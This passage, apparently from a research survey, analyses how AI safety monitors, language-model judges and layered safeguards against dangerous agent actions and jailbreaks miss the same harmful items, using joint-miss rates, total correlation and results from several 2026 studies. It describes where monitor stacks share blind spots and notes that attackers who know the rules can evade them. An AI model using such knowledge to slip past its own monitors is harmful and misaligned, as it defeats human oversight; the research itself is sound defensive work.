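Chen points out that if a system always outputs one of its models' answers, it must be wrong whenever all the models are wrong. On MATH-500 this limits accuracy to 94.8%, 11 percentage points above the best single model. Reaching the limit requires knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four methods for this on a smaller pool of 15 models, and none achieved more than 9% of the available gain. Monitors can reach the limit on harmful items without this knowledge by using the any-flag rule, but the rule produces more false alarms.

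Simple voting often did worse than picking one good model. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On a hard general-knowledge test, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member of the group, because weak models outvoted strong ones. When Chen compared models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

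Kohli tested whether better voting methods could make up for correlated errors. The Dawid–Skene method estimates both each judge's typical mistakes and the correct labels, without an answer key. It was slightly worse than a majority vote on the main dataset and closed 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges on AlphaNLI, its best result. Giving more weight to accurate judges had almost no effect. Weights based on the matrix of phi values closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI. On every dataset except the main one, the best single judge beat all of these methods, although finding that judge requires labeled data.

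Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets, represent the dependence between votes directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write the probability of a set of votes, for a given true label, as proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼxⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖxⱼxₖ),

where xⱼ is judge j's vote (0 or 1) and the second sum runs over all pairs. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes 1, and Wⱼₖ sets how strongly judges j and k tend to do so together. If the W values are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the correlations. If they differ, the rule also includes products of votes, and agreement between two judges can itself be evidence for one label.

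In one of their examples, judges 1 and 3 usually agree, and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judges 2 and 3 vote 1 and judge 1 votes 0. Given each judge's correct error rates, a method that assumes independence calculates a 97% probability that the true label is 1. The correct probability is 4%, because this combination of votes is rare under either label but 25 times rarer when the label is 1.

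They tested the method with six language-model judges and fitted it without correct labels. On comments that people had rated for toxicity, the task closest to safety monitoring, it reached 79% accuracy, compared with 72% for a weighted majority vote and 69% for a simple majority vote. It also beat the weighted vote by 7 or 8 percentage points on a relevance task and on judging summaries. These gains are much larger than any in Kohli's tests, but the main comparison leaves out the best single judge, which was the hardest baseline to beat in those tests.

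For each true label, an Ising model can represent each judge's individual tendency and the dependence between pairs of judges, but it has no free terms for groups of three or more. It is the same distribution as the pairwise maximum-entropy fit that Schneidman and colleagues use. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that a strong hidden factor, such as difficulty, produces higher-order terms that the model omits, and that an analyst can add terms for triples. Without higher-order terms, the model can badly underestimate joint misses, as the pairwise fit did for panel A.

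Turkmen and colleagues use mutual information to choose which models to combine. Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the correct label, Y. If S is the set of models already chosen, X stands for answers and E for errors, the gain from adding model j is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S),

provided that the pattern of errors does not depend on the correct label. The terms resemble Brown's relevancy, redundancy and conditional redundancy, but X_S and E_S cover the whole chosen set at once instead of one pair at a time. The method can therefore use dependence of any order among the models it selects.

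Using dependence of every order requires a lot of data. Turkmen and colleagues combine the models' answers by looking up how often each full pattern of votes occurred with each label in 80% of their dataset. On the medical questions, five selected models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.1% for the best single model and 17.0% for the five most accurate ones. With all 12 models, the error rate rose to 18.8%. Twelve models can produce 4,096 vote patterns, and there were only about 6,700 items to learn from, so many patterns were rare or absent.

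Their paper also derives a limit on what adding models can achieve. If every model has error rate ε, and every pair has the same hidden correlation ρ in a Gaussian copula, the error rate of the best combining rule approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the medical panel's average error rate of 25.4% and average correlation of 0.55, this gives about 19%. The five selected models did better because they were more accurate than average. Unlike the selection method, this formula depends only on individual error rates and pairwise correlations, and the Gaussian assumption supplies everything else.

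The limit applies to the majority vote, which is the best combining rule under these assumptions when the two labels are equally common, but not to joint misses. For panel A's 5% miss rate and hidden correlation of 0.48, the formula gives a miss rate of 0.9% on harmful items for a very large panel's majority vote. This is close to the 1% that the shared cause produces, even though the same copula badly underestimates a large panel's joint-miss rate. A copula can therefore be accurate for a system that uses majority voting but far too optimistic for one that uses the any-flag rule.

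## Joint misses measured in stacks of safeguards

Before an AI agent deletes a database or sends a password to another server, a developer can check the proposed action with fixed rules, language-model judges, or both. In October 2026, Chenglin Yang tested a stack that used both in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. One layer was a set of 174 rules that each search the action's text for a pattern. The other four layers were the judges GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). All five layers checked the same 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

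Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would have missed about six of the same actions (1.1%), but they shared 29 misses (5.2%). The rule layer missed 75 actions (13.4%). Opus also missed seven of these (1.3% of all actions), about as many as expected if their misses were independent.

The other pairs showed the same contrast. Phi ranged from 0.15 to 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and from −0.04 to 0.04 for the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge. Total correlation is about 0.09 bits for Haiku and Opus and 0.0002 bits for the rules and Opus. The figure for the rules and Opus is indistinguishable from zero, since independent monitors would average about 0.001 bits in a sample of this size.

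A judge from another company did not help much. Yang ran a DeepSeek model on 431 of the dangerous actions, and its misses correlated with those of all four other judges (phi of 0.27 to 0.44) but had no detectable correlation with those of the rules (0.06).

These results do not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Yang could not confirm that the odds ratio was between 0.5 and 2 for any of the four rule–judge pairs. Three pairs had too little data. The fourth, the rules and Sonnet, had enough data, but its 90% interval of 0.36 to 1.35 extended below 0.5. In a second test, on 558 risky code snippets from another research team, each layer missed most of them, and the rule–judge pairs were only about halfway between full dependence and independence. Nobody tried to evade the layers in either test, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

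### The equivalent number of independent layers

Yang summarizes a stack by asking how many independent layers would miss as much as it does. If P is the joint-miss rate of m layers, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates (the m-th root of their product), the answer is

n = ln P / ln g.

If the layers are independent, P = gᵐ and n = m. In general, n = m − ln R / ln(1/g), where R is the joint-miss ratio, so n falls below m when the layers miss together more often than independent layers would. Haiku and Opus are equivalent to 1.32 independent layers. The rules and Opus are equivalent to 2.06, slightly more than two, because they shared fewer misses than they would if they were independent.

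The lowest possible value of n is usually above 1. A stack can't jointly miss more items than its most accurate layer misses alone, so n is at least

ln p_min / ln g,

where p_min is the lowest of the separate miss rates. This floor is 1 only if all the layers have the same miss rate. Yang also tested a crude blocklist that misses 85.7% of dangerous actions. When paired with a judge, it has a floor of at least 1.83, so its observed values of 1.91 to 1.97 say little about independence.

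Unlike Kish's effective number of votes, n is calculated from the joint-miss rate, so it reflects dependence of every order. Panel A, the earlier example with a 1% shared cause, has an n of about 1.5, whereas Kish's formula gives it 2.2 votes. But n may depend on very few joint misses. Only two actions got past all five of Yang's layers, which gives an n of 2.25 with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 3.1. If there are no joint misses, n has only a lower bound.

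### Accuracy alone and value in a stack

Developers usually choose a monitor by its accuracy when tested alone. Yang's results show why that accuracy can be a poor guide to what the monitor adds to a stack of safeguards.

The layers could also return "review", which sends the action to a human. The three Claude judges jointly missed 26 actions if a review counts as a catch, and 32 if it counts as a miss. The table shows how many of these each additional layer caught.

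| Layer added to the three Claude judges | Own miss rate (review = catch) | Joint misses caught, of 26 | Own miss rate (review = miss) | Joint misses caught, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.4% | 22 | 13.9% | 28 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud-security rules | 10.0% | 22 | 11.1% | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 1.4% | 21 | 9.8% | 13 |
| Crude blocklist | 85.7% | 2 | 85.7% | 2 |

When reviews are counted as catches, the GPT-5.5 judge missed far fewer actions than the rule layer but caught one fewer of the Claude judges' joint misses. The extra cloud-security rules made the rule layer more accurate on its own but added nothing to the stack. Nearly all the actions they newly caught came from one set of cloud and infrastructure actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

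Low accuracy still matters when layers' errors are independent, because a layer that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through about half of those the other layer misses. The rule layer missed 53% of that same set of 87 dangerous actions, which the standard rules were not designed for.

Whether a "review" verdict counts as a catch matters mostly for GPT-5.5, which returned one for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judges did so for 2 to 17, and the rules for 3. If no human acts on these referrals, GPT-5.5's miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%, and it catches 13 of the Claude judges' joint misses (out of a slightly larger total) instead of 21. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with this choice, and counting reviews as catches favored GPT-5.5 in all five. A developer should count them as catches only if someone will review the actions.

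### Total correlation among the judges

No published study appears to have calculated total correlation on the misses of safety monitors. Yang's counts are detailed enough to calculate it for the three Claude judges, because the numbers of individual, pairwise and three-way misses determine the counts for all eight miss patterns. In the table, reviews count as catches, and the last column gives the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the pair tables.

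| Judges that missed the action | Observed | Expected if independent | Expected from the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 442 | 372 | 440 |
| Haiku only | 13 | 44 | 15 |
| Opus only | 7 | 44 | 9 |
| Sonnet only | 29 | 76 | 31 |
| Haiku and Opus | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 23 | 9 | 21 |
| All three | 26 | 1 | 28 |

The total correlation is about 0.34 bits, far above the 0.005 bits that chance would produce on average. But the pair tables account for about 98% of it and predict 28 joint misses, close to the observed 26.

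In this case, the pair tables already narrow the possible number of joint misses. Opus missed 59 actions, of which it shared 29 with Haiku and 49 with Sonnet. Since 29 and 49 add up to 78, which is 19 more than 59, all three judges must have missed at least 19 of the same actions. Li's formula therefore limits the number of joint misses to between 19 and 29. Total correlation confirms that these judges are strongly dependent, but it adds almost nothing to what the pair tables show about their joint misses.

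The gap between the voting rules is much larger. A majority vote of the three judges would miss 69 actions, while the any-flag rule would miss only 26. The majority vote would miss only 24 if the judges were independent. As it is, it would do worse than Haiku or Opus alone.

Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge gives a real example of why total correlation is a poor way to compare stacks of different sizes. Yang's counts also determine all 16 patterns for the four judges, again with reviews counted as catches. The fourth judge cuts joint misses from 26 to 5, but total correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.38 bits. The joint-miss ratio also rises, from about 25 to about 330, because the number of joint misses expected under independence falls by a larger factor than the actual number. Of these three measures, only the joint-miss rate shows that the larger stack is safer under the any-flag rule.

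The published counts aren't enough to determine how often each of the 32 possible patterns of verdicts occurs in the full stack of five layers. But Yang has released every layer's verdict on every action, so other researchers could calculate the stack's total correlation directly.

### Seven safeguards around a chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a different kind of stack, with seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful content. Two of the safeguards are filters that look for unusual text, two are probes that read the chatbot's internal activity, and one is a guard model, Llama Guard 3. Another adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the last has the chatbot answer several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority response. These last two are not monitors in the usual sense.

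The study counts a failure when a harmful response gets past a safeguard, so the result depends on the chatbot as well as the safeguard. The main tests used 100 harmful requests and Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chatbot with weak safety training.

The first version, from August 2026, found a positive phi, between 0.30 and 0.75, in all 15 pairs it could measure. For example, the two probes failed on 68% and 60% of requests when attacked separately. Both failed on the same 58% of requests, compared with the 41% expected if their failures were independent. Across the 15 pairs, the joint failure rate was 7 to 17 percentage points higher than expected under independence. The 15 pairs exclude those with the guard model, which failed on only one request, too few to estimate a correlation.

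In the November revision, Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that an earlier version reused the same random numbers when testing different safeguards, so the automated attack could replay the same steps against two of them and make them look more alike than they were. The new version uses separate random numbers and repeats each test three times. Phi for the 15 pairs now ranges from 0.49 to 0.65.

The revision also adds a control that compares separate runs of the attack against the chatbot with no safeguards. Two such runs had an average correlation (phi) of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.03, which is well within the variation between runs. The pairs are clearly not independent, but a phi near 0.6 is no evidence that two safeguards share a weakness, because the same requests tend to succeed even without safeguards.

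### Failures on separate tests and in the assembled stack

The correlations above come from attacking each safeguard separately, so they show which requests are a problem for several safeguards, but not whether one prompt would get past them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts and attacked the assembled stack directly.

On the shared prompts, one of the text filters and one of the probes had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both had the same results as the chatbot with no safeguards. Without that chatbot as a control, a developer might mistake this for perfect common-mode failure and search for a shared blind spot.

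Attacking the safeguards separately did not accurately predict how often the assembled stack would fail. With the guard model removed, all six remaining safeguards failed on the same 47% of requests when attacked separately, but the assembled stack failed on 57%. The August version had reported an error in the opposite direction, with a predicted failure rate of 19% and no failures when the stack itself was attacked. Counting joint failures from separate attacks is therefore a poor substitute for testing the whole system, even if the analyst uses the right measure of dependence.

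With the guard model included, the seven-layer stack failed on 2.3% of requests, not a statistically significant improvement on the guard model's 3.0% alone. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, while the guard model alone refused 26. The stack refused 23 harmless requests that no safeguard refused when tested alone, because some safeguards change the text that others receive.

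The guard model failed on 19% of requests instead of 3% when tested against a different automated attack with about a thirtieth of the search budget. A joint-miss rate measured against one kind of attack may therefore be a poor guide to the rate against another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured the whole set of safeguards, not only pairs. One of their measures is called entropy, though it is not Shannon entropy. It reflects how evenly the safeguards split between failing and holding on each request. It averaged 0.44 for the seven safeguards, compared with 0.77 for independent ones with the same failure rates. A request scores zero if it defeats every safeguard or if it defeats none. Like total correlation, this measure therefore shows that the safeguards are dependent, but not whether they tend to fail together or hold together.

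### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism

Both studies tried to find out how much of the dependence came from some items being harder than others, but neither could separate this from the effect of a shared mechanism.

The August study grouped requests by how many of the other safeguards had failed on them, then checked whether each pair still failed together within groups. After correction for multiple tests, only the two probes did. This seemed to point to a shared weakness, since both probes read the same chatbot's internal activity. But when the researchers graded every response five times and used the majority grade, three pairs still failed together. When they recalibrated the safeguards' thresholds on other data, only a text filter and a probe did, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the two probes shared a weakness.

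The November version measures difficulty by how often each request succeeded with no safeguard present. Accounting for difficulty reduced the average phi among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. The drop was only 34% on Llama 2, a second chatbot with stronger safety training, so the safeguards alone do not determine the share that difficulty explains.

For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair missed it. Difficulty explains 54% of the judges' excess joint misses when the score counts only the other two judges' misses, and 32% when it also counts the rule layer's. If reviews count as misses, these figures become 62% and 48%.

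A difficulty score built from other monitors' misses can overstate or understate difficulty. If all the judges share a blind spot, the score will count it as difficulty. But if the score comes from a monitor for which different cases are hard, such as the rule layer, it will leave some real difficulty unexplained, and that remainder will look like a shared mechanism. The dependence that remains after adjusting for the score is therefore not evidence of either difficulty or a shared mechanism.

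Yang also tested whether a shared weakness to disguise could explain joint misses, by marking actions whose commands were encoded or otherwise disguised. At a given level of difficulty, both judges in a pair missed disguised actions less often than undisguised ones, the opposite of what a shared weakness would produce. However, the test was weak because no pair had more than three joint misses among the disguised actions.

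Alotaibi and Ahmed say that establishing whether the chatbot itself is the shared cause of the seven safeguards' joint misses would require changing the chatbot's underlying model while keeping the safeguards fixed. Their tests on two chatbots don't do this cleanly, because they retrained the probes for the second chatbot and the attack succeeded far less often on it.

### What guard-model benchmarks leave out

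Far more data on guard models exists than these two studies use, but researchers usually publish it as separate scores for each guard, which don't show joint misses. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on prompts, chatbot responses and the reasoning behind those responses. They reported each guard's false-negative rate (its miss rate), false-positive rate and F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were correct. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also gives separate false-positive and false-negative rates, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists each guard's false alarms on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words.

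Monitors' separate miss rates do not determine their joint-miss rate. For m monitors, the joint rate can be as high as the lowest separate miss rate, and as low as the sum of the miss rates minus m − 1, or zero if that is negative. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. They would both be wrong on the same item 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. For three guards that each miss 5%, the highest possible joint-miss rate is 400 times the rate under independence. F1 scores constrain the joint-miss rate even less, because guards with very different miss rates can have the same F1.

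In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) formed all 20 possible panels of three from six small language models and used majority votes to judge responses from five chatbots. They show that responses flagged by more judges are more likely to be harmful. Counts of harmful responses by number of flags would give the joint-miss rate, but not phi or total correlation, because those also depend on which judges missed each response.

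Their results also show that a mixed panel does not always miss fewer harmful responses. For three of the five chatbots, three copies of one Llama model caught more harmful responses than the median mixed panel. For GLM-4-9B-Chat, the three copies caught 50% and the median mixed panel caught 44%. The six judges differed widely in accuracy, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity.

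*DefenseComposer* (2026) reports results for 66 variants of defenses against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), including stacks of defenses. Results for a stack show how often it fails as a whole, which is what a developer most needs to know. But that failure rate does not show which defenses failed on the same cases or how a different combination would perform.

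Studies of other automated systems also suggest that joint errors are worth reporting. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two triage agents were both wrong on 13.4% of 82,332 cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The agents agreed on 1,625 of the 1,793 cases where the system underestimated the danger, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would have missed them.

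False alarms are a poor substitute for data on misses. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared errors from five models that searched computer logs for attacks, and found that most false alarms came from only one or two models. It did not make the same comparison for misses, because a model that misses an attack often names nothing suspicious and gives no reasoning. Misses are therefore hard to explain, but researchers can still count them if the test items have labels.

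Researchers who have already run several guard models on the same labeled items could fill most of this gap by releasing a file with one row per item, one column per guard and a column for the correct label. Anyone could then calculate the joint-miss rate, the pairwise correlations and the total correlation for any subset of the guards.

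## Shared training data, shared labels and shared difficulty

Monitors that learned from the same data are unlikely to be independent. Total correlation is still valid for them, as it is for any set of monitors, including identical copies, because it measures how far the set departs from independence. However, shared training data can undermine the theory behind majority voting, the methods that infer correct labels from votes, and the test used to find the misses.

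Suppose monitors A and B are the same model under two names, and that model is wrong on 20% of items. Monitor C learned from different data and is wrong on 10%, independently of the other two. If all three monitors made errors independently, a majority vote would be wrong on 7.2% of items. Instead it is wrong on 20%, because A and B always vote the same way and so decide the result.

The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates accuracy without an answer key, also fails here. It assumes that votes are independent once the correct label is known, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. A and B always agree, and C agrees with them on 74% of items. The best fit gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C 74%, when the true figures are 80% and 90%. Total correlation on the harmful items is still correct, at 0.72 bits, which is the value for one duplicated monitor with a 20% miss rate.

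Hossain and colleagues note that language-model judges share pretraining data, model families and later training, so their dependence may not fit such assumptions. Some newer methods also account for each voter's skill and each item's difficulty. According to Balasubramanian and colleagues, most still assume that votes are independent once those quantities are known.

### Leaked items and wrong labels

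Test items often come from public datasets, which may also be in the monitors' training data. Suppose 40% of the harmful items in a test leaked this way, and every monitor learned to catch them. If a shared cause makes all the monitors miss 1% of new harmful items, as in panel A, the joint-miss rate on the test will be about 0.6%. If the leaked items include every example of the disguise that defeats the monitors, the test will show no shared failure.

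A leak can also create dependence because the leaked items form an easy group. Three monitors that independently miss 5% of new items would have a joint-miss ratio of 2.8 on this test instead of 1. The leak therefore makes the joint-miss rate too low and the ratio too high.

Training on one part of a dataset and testing on another can have a milder version of the same effect. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard 3 on the labels of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The model's F1 score rose by 19 points on BeaverTails, 13 on a second benchmark and only one on a third, and fell by two on a fourth. If several monitors in a stack learned from BeaverTails, their joint-miss rate on that dataset will probably understate their rate on other traffic. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues,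 2026) notes that existing checks can find some direct leaks but are less reliable for paraphrased items.

Labeling errors can also hide joint misses. Suppose a language model labels panel A's test items and shares the three monitors' blind spot. It labels as harmless the 1% of items that all three miss, so those items drop out of the miss counts. Each monitor misses about 4% of the remaining items independently of the others, so the measured total correlation is zero.

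The opposite mistake, labeling harmless items as harmful, can produce panel A's results even when the monitors' errors are independent. Suppose three monitors each miss 4% of harmful items independently, but 1% of the items labeled harmful are harmless and all three monitors correctly pass them. The expected counts are identical to panel A's, with a phi of 0.19, a total correlation of 0.054 bits and a joint-miss ratio of about 80. Someone has to read the items to tell wrong labels from a shared cause, because the miss patterns are the same.

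Chen writes on the project page *CO · FAILURE* that shared blind spots among today's leading models are rare "once the grading is right". Some of the answer keys in Chen's own mathematics test may have been wrong. A developer who reads the monitors' joint misses can remove the false ones, which are harmless items labeled harmful. Wrong labels can also hide joint misses, because a harmful item labeled harmless isn't counted as a miss when every monitor passes it. To find these, the developer also needs to check a sample of the items that were labeled harmless and that every monitor passed.

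Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, showed how labels from a related model distort results. They used one language model as a judge of others, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Models from the judge's own company or family often gained the most. Judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

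### Thirteen judges on three datasets

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 open-weight models score chatbot responses from three datasets. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.71 on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the reference labels, and 0.49 on both HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, where people supplied them. They attribute the difference to the source of the labels, arguing that models trained on similar ratings converge on similar scores.

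Replacing GPT-4's labels with human ones would not change the 0.71 correlation, because it is calculated only from the judges' raw scores. GPT-4's ratings could still have affected the correlation indirectly if the judges learned from them, but the study did not test this.

The datasets also differ in other ways. The judges rated honesty and truthfulness on UltraFeedback, and complexity and verbosity on HelpSteer 2. The HelpSteer 3 score is the difference between the ratings of two responses, which cancels some of each judge's bias. The released data include only 100 HelpSteer 3 samples, compared with 1,000 for each of the other datasets. Judges' scores also correlate when the judges all recognize good responses, so even a correlation of 0.71 does not measure shared error. A cleaner test would collect GPT-4 and human labels for the same responses and compare the judges' errors against each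 set of labels.

### Why separately built monitors fail together

Even with perfect labels and no shared data, monitors can miss the same items because some are harder than others. As the first section explained, Eckhardt and Lee showed that the excess of joint misses equals the variance of θ, the probability that a randomly drawn monitor misses a given item. In symbols,

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

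The second equality is the definition of variance, and (E[θ])² is the joint-miss rate that independence predicts for two monitors. For m monitors, the joint-miss rate is E[θᵐ]. The beta-binomial model that fitted Kohli's nine judges is the case where θ has a beta distribution.

Dividing by E[θ] gives the chance that the second monitor misses an item that the first has missed:

E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

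When one monitor misses an item, that is evidence that the item is hard, so other monitors are more likely to miss it too. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an example of four possible programs and five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs chosen separately would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example they both fail on 0.37%, so if one fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) concludes that correlated failure remains a problem when language models write the programs.

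The result is an average over all the monitors that developers might have built, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that every monitor comes from the same development method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed this assumption by giving each method its own difficulty function. For one monitor built with method A and one with method B,

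P(both miss) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance between two methods' miss rates can be negative, so monitors built by different methods can in theory have fewer joint misses than independent monitors would. Suppose half of the harmful items are encoded text and half are requests framed as fiction. Method A produces monitors that miss 9% of the encoded items and 1% of the fictional ones, and method B does the reverse, so each monitor misses 5% overall. If misses are independent within each type of item, two monitors from method A both miss 0.41% of items, but one from each method both miss only 0.09%, compared with 0.25% under full independence.

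In this model, two teams that use the same training examples will probably find the same items difficult, which raises the covariance. Different data may lower it, though Littlewood and colleagues see no current way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn against choosing methods for diversity alone. If method B produces much weaker monitors than method A, a mixed pair may miss more items than two monitors from method A would.

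The advantage of mixing methods also depends on the voting rule. Littlewood and Miller found that when a system fails only if all its parts fail, developers should divide the parts as evenly as possible among equally good methods. Five monitors built with three methods, for example, should be split 2–2–1 rather than 3–1–1. They found no such simple rule for majority votes among three. Suppose three kinds of item each make up 2.5% of harmful items. Methods A and B always miss the first kind, B and C the second, and A and C the third, so every monitor misses 5%. In a panel with one monitor from each method, no item is missed by all three monitors, but the majority vote misses 7.5%, compared with 5% for three monitors from the same method.

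### Total correlation at a given level of difficulty

To separate dependence due to difficulty from other dependence, an analyst can calculate total correlation conditional on a difficulty score D:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ | D) = Σ H(Xᵢ | D) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | D).

Conditional total correlation given D is the total correlation within each level of difficulty, averaged over the levels. In the example of 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard items, it is zero, while the ordinary total correlation is 0.089 bits. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, it is always zero if D records difficulty exactly. If outside reviewers' ratings were unrelated to the shared cause in panel A, conditioning on them would leave the panel's total correlation at 0.054 bits.

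A difficulty score based on the errors of the monitors under test can seem to explain all their joint misses, but it can also create dependence. If D is the number of monitors that missed the item, panel A's joint misses contribute nothing to conditional total correlation, yet the total rises to 0.13 bits. Conditioning on D creates this dependence because, among items that exactly one monitor missed, a miss by the first monitor means that the others caught the item. For the same reason, three independent monitors with 5% miss rates would have a conditional total correlation of 0.17 bits.

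Kuai and colleagues avoid this artificial dependence by basing each pair's difficulty score on the other models' errors. But conditioning on that score can still remove dependence that comes from a real shared cause. Suppose ten monitors all miss the same 1% of items and otherwise err independently. For any pair, the other eight monitors all miss those items and almost never all miss any other item. The affected items therefore get the highest difficulty scores, and the pair's total correlation conditional on the score is essentially zero, even though all of their dependence comes from the shared cause.

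If the cause affected only two of the ten monitors, the other eight would catch most of the affected items, and the pair's dependence would remain. This kind of difficulty score can therefore reveal clusters within a group of models but can hide a failure that the whole group shares.

### What predicts shared errors

Kim and colleagues analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time, respectively.

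Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added about 8 points, and models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. A few pairs agreed often despite having no obvious connection. For example, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

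Wrong answer keys could explain part of the effect of accuracy. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models err independently and choose at random among the wrong options. If each model truly errs on 40% of questions, they agree on about 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each truly errs on only 2%, they agree on about 96% of those questions, because in most of them both models chose the correct answer and the key was wrong. Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect, since the comparison with random choice ignores them.

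These rates do not apply to monitors, because two monitors that both miss a harmful item always agree. Kim and colleagues' measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which is what matters for joint misses.

Kuai and colleagues measured both aspects in 18 models from six families, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions. Their behavioral entanglement index (BEI) compares joint errors with the number expected at each question's difficulty. In the version behind their main results, it is the average over questions of

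(1 − d)(YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ),

where Y is 1 for an error, p is the model's expected error rate at that difficulty, and d is the share of the other models that erred. The factor 1 − d gives more weight to joint errors on easy questions. Their second index, cumulative information gain (CIG), covers questions that both models got wrong. It adds up

(−log c)(Z − c)

over those questions and divides by the total number of questions. Z is 1 if the two models chose the same wrong option, and c is the chance of that, given how popular each wrong option was with the other models.

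The pair of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had the highest value on both indices. Of the ten pairs with the highest BEI, six were within the Llama or Qwen family and the other four paired a Llama model with a Qwen model. CIG also linked models from different companies, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both indices predicted which models' wrong answers a judge would accept too readily, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 on separate law and business questions. Mutual information, which is total correlation for two variables, had a correlation of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. BEI's advantage depended on the weighting factor 1 − d. Without it, BEI's correlation fell to 0.29, and on a mathematics test it fell from 0.44 to 0.03. The indices did little to improve voting. Weighting three judges by both accuracy and dependence gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for weighting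 by accuracy alone and 84.7% for a simple majority.

A different approach predicts shared errors from how models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of answers together and separately, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then repeated the calculation with each answer's bytes in random order to remove the effects of text length and character frequencies. They call the remainder, which depends on how the text is ordered, inferred generative-process diversity.

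Pairs with higher diversity shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. After Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between diversity and shared wrong answers was −0.216, with a 95% interval of −0.309 to −0.122. The effect is modest, and the correlation shrank to −0.106 when they measured similarity of meaning with a stronger model.

They also used the measure to choose groups of five models. Majority votes by the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The number of questions that all five models got wrong fell by only 0.39 per 100. The any-flag rule misses a problem only when every monitor misses it, so a developer who uses that rule should expect a smaller benefit than the voting result suggests.

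### Why the studies disagree

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, August 2026) reports results that seem to contradict much of this. Zinner analyzed past answers from 395 models to 27,842 items. The median agreement between two models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. Zinner then fitted a statistical model of each item's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The median correlation between the remaining errors was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the overlap was consistent with shared difficulty.

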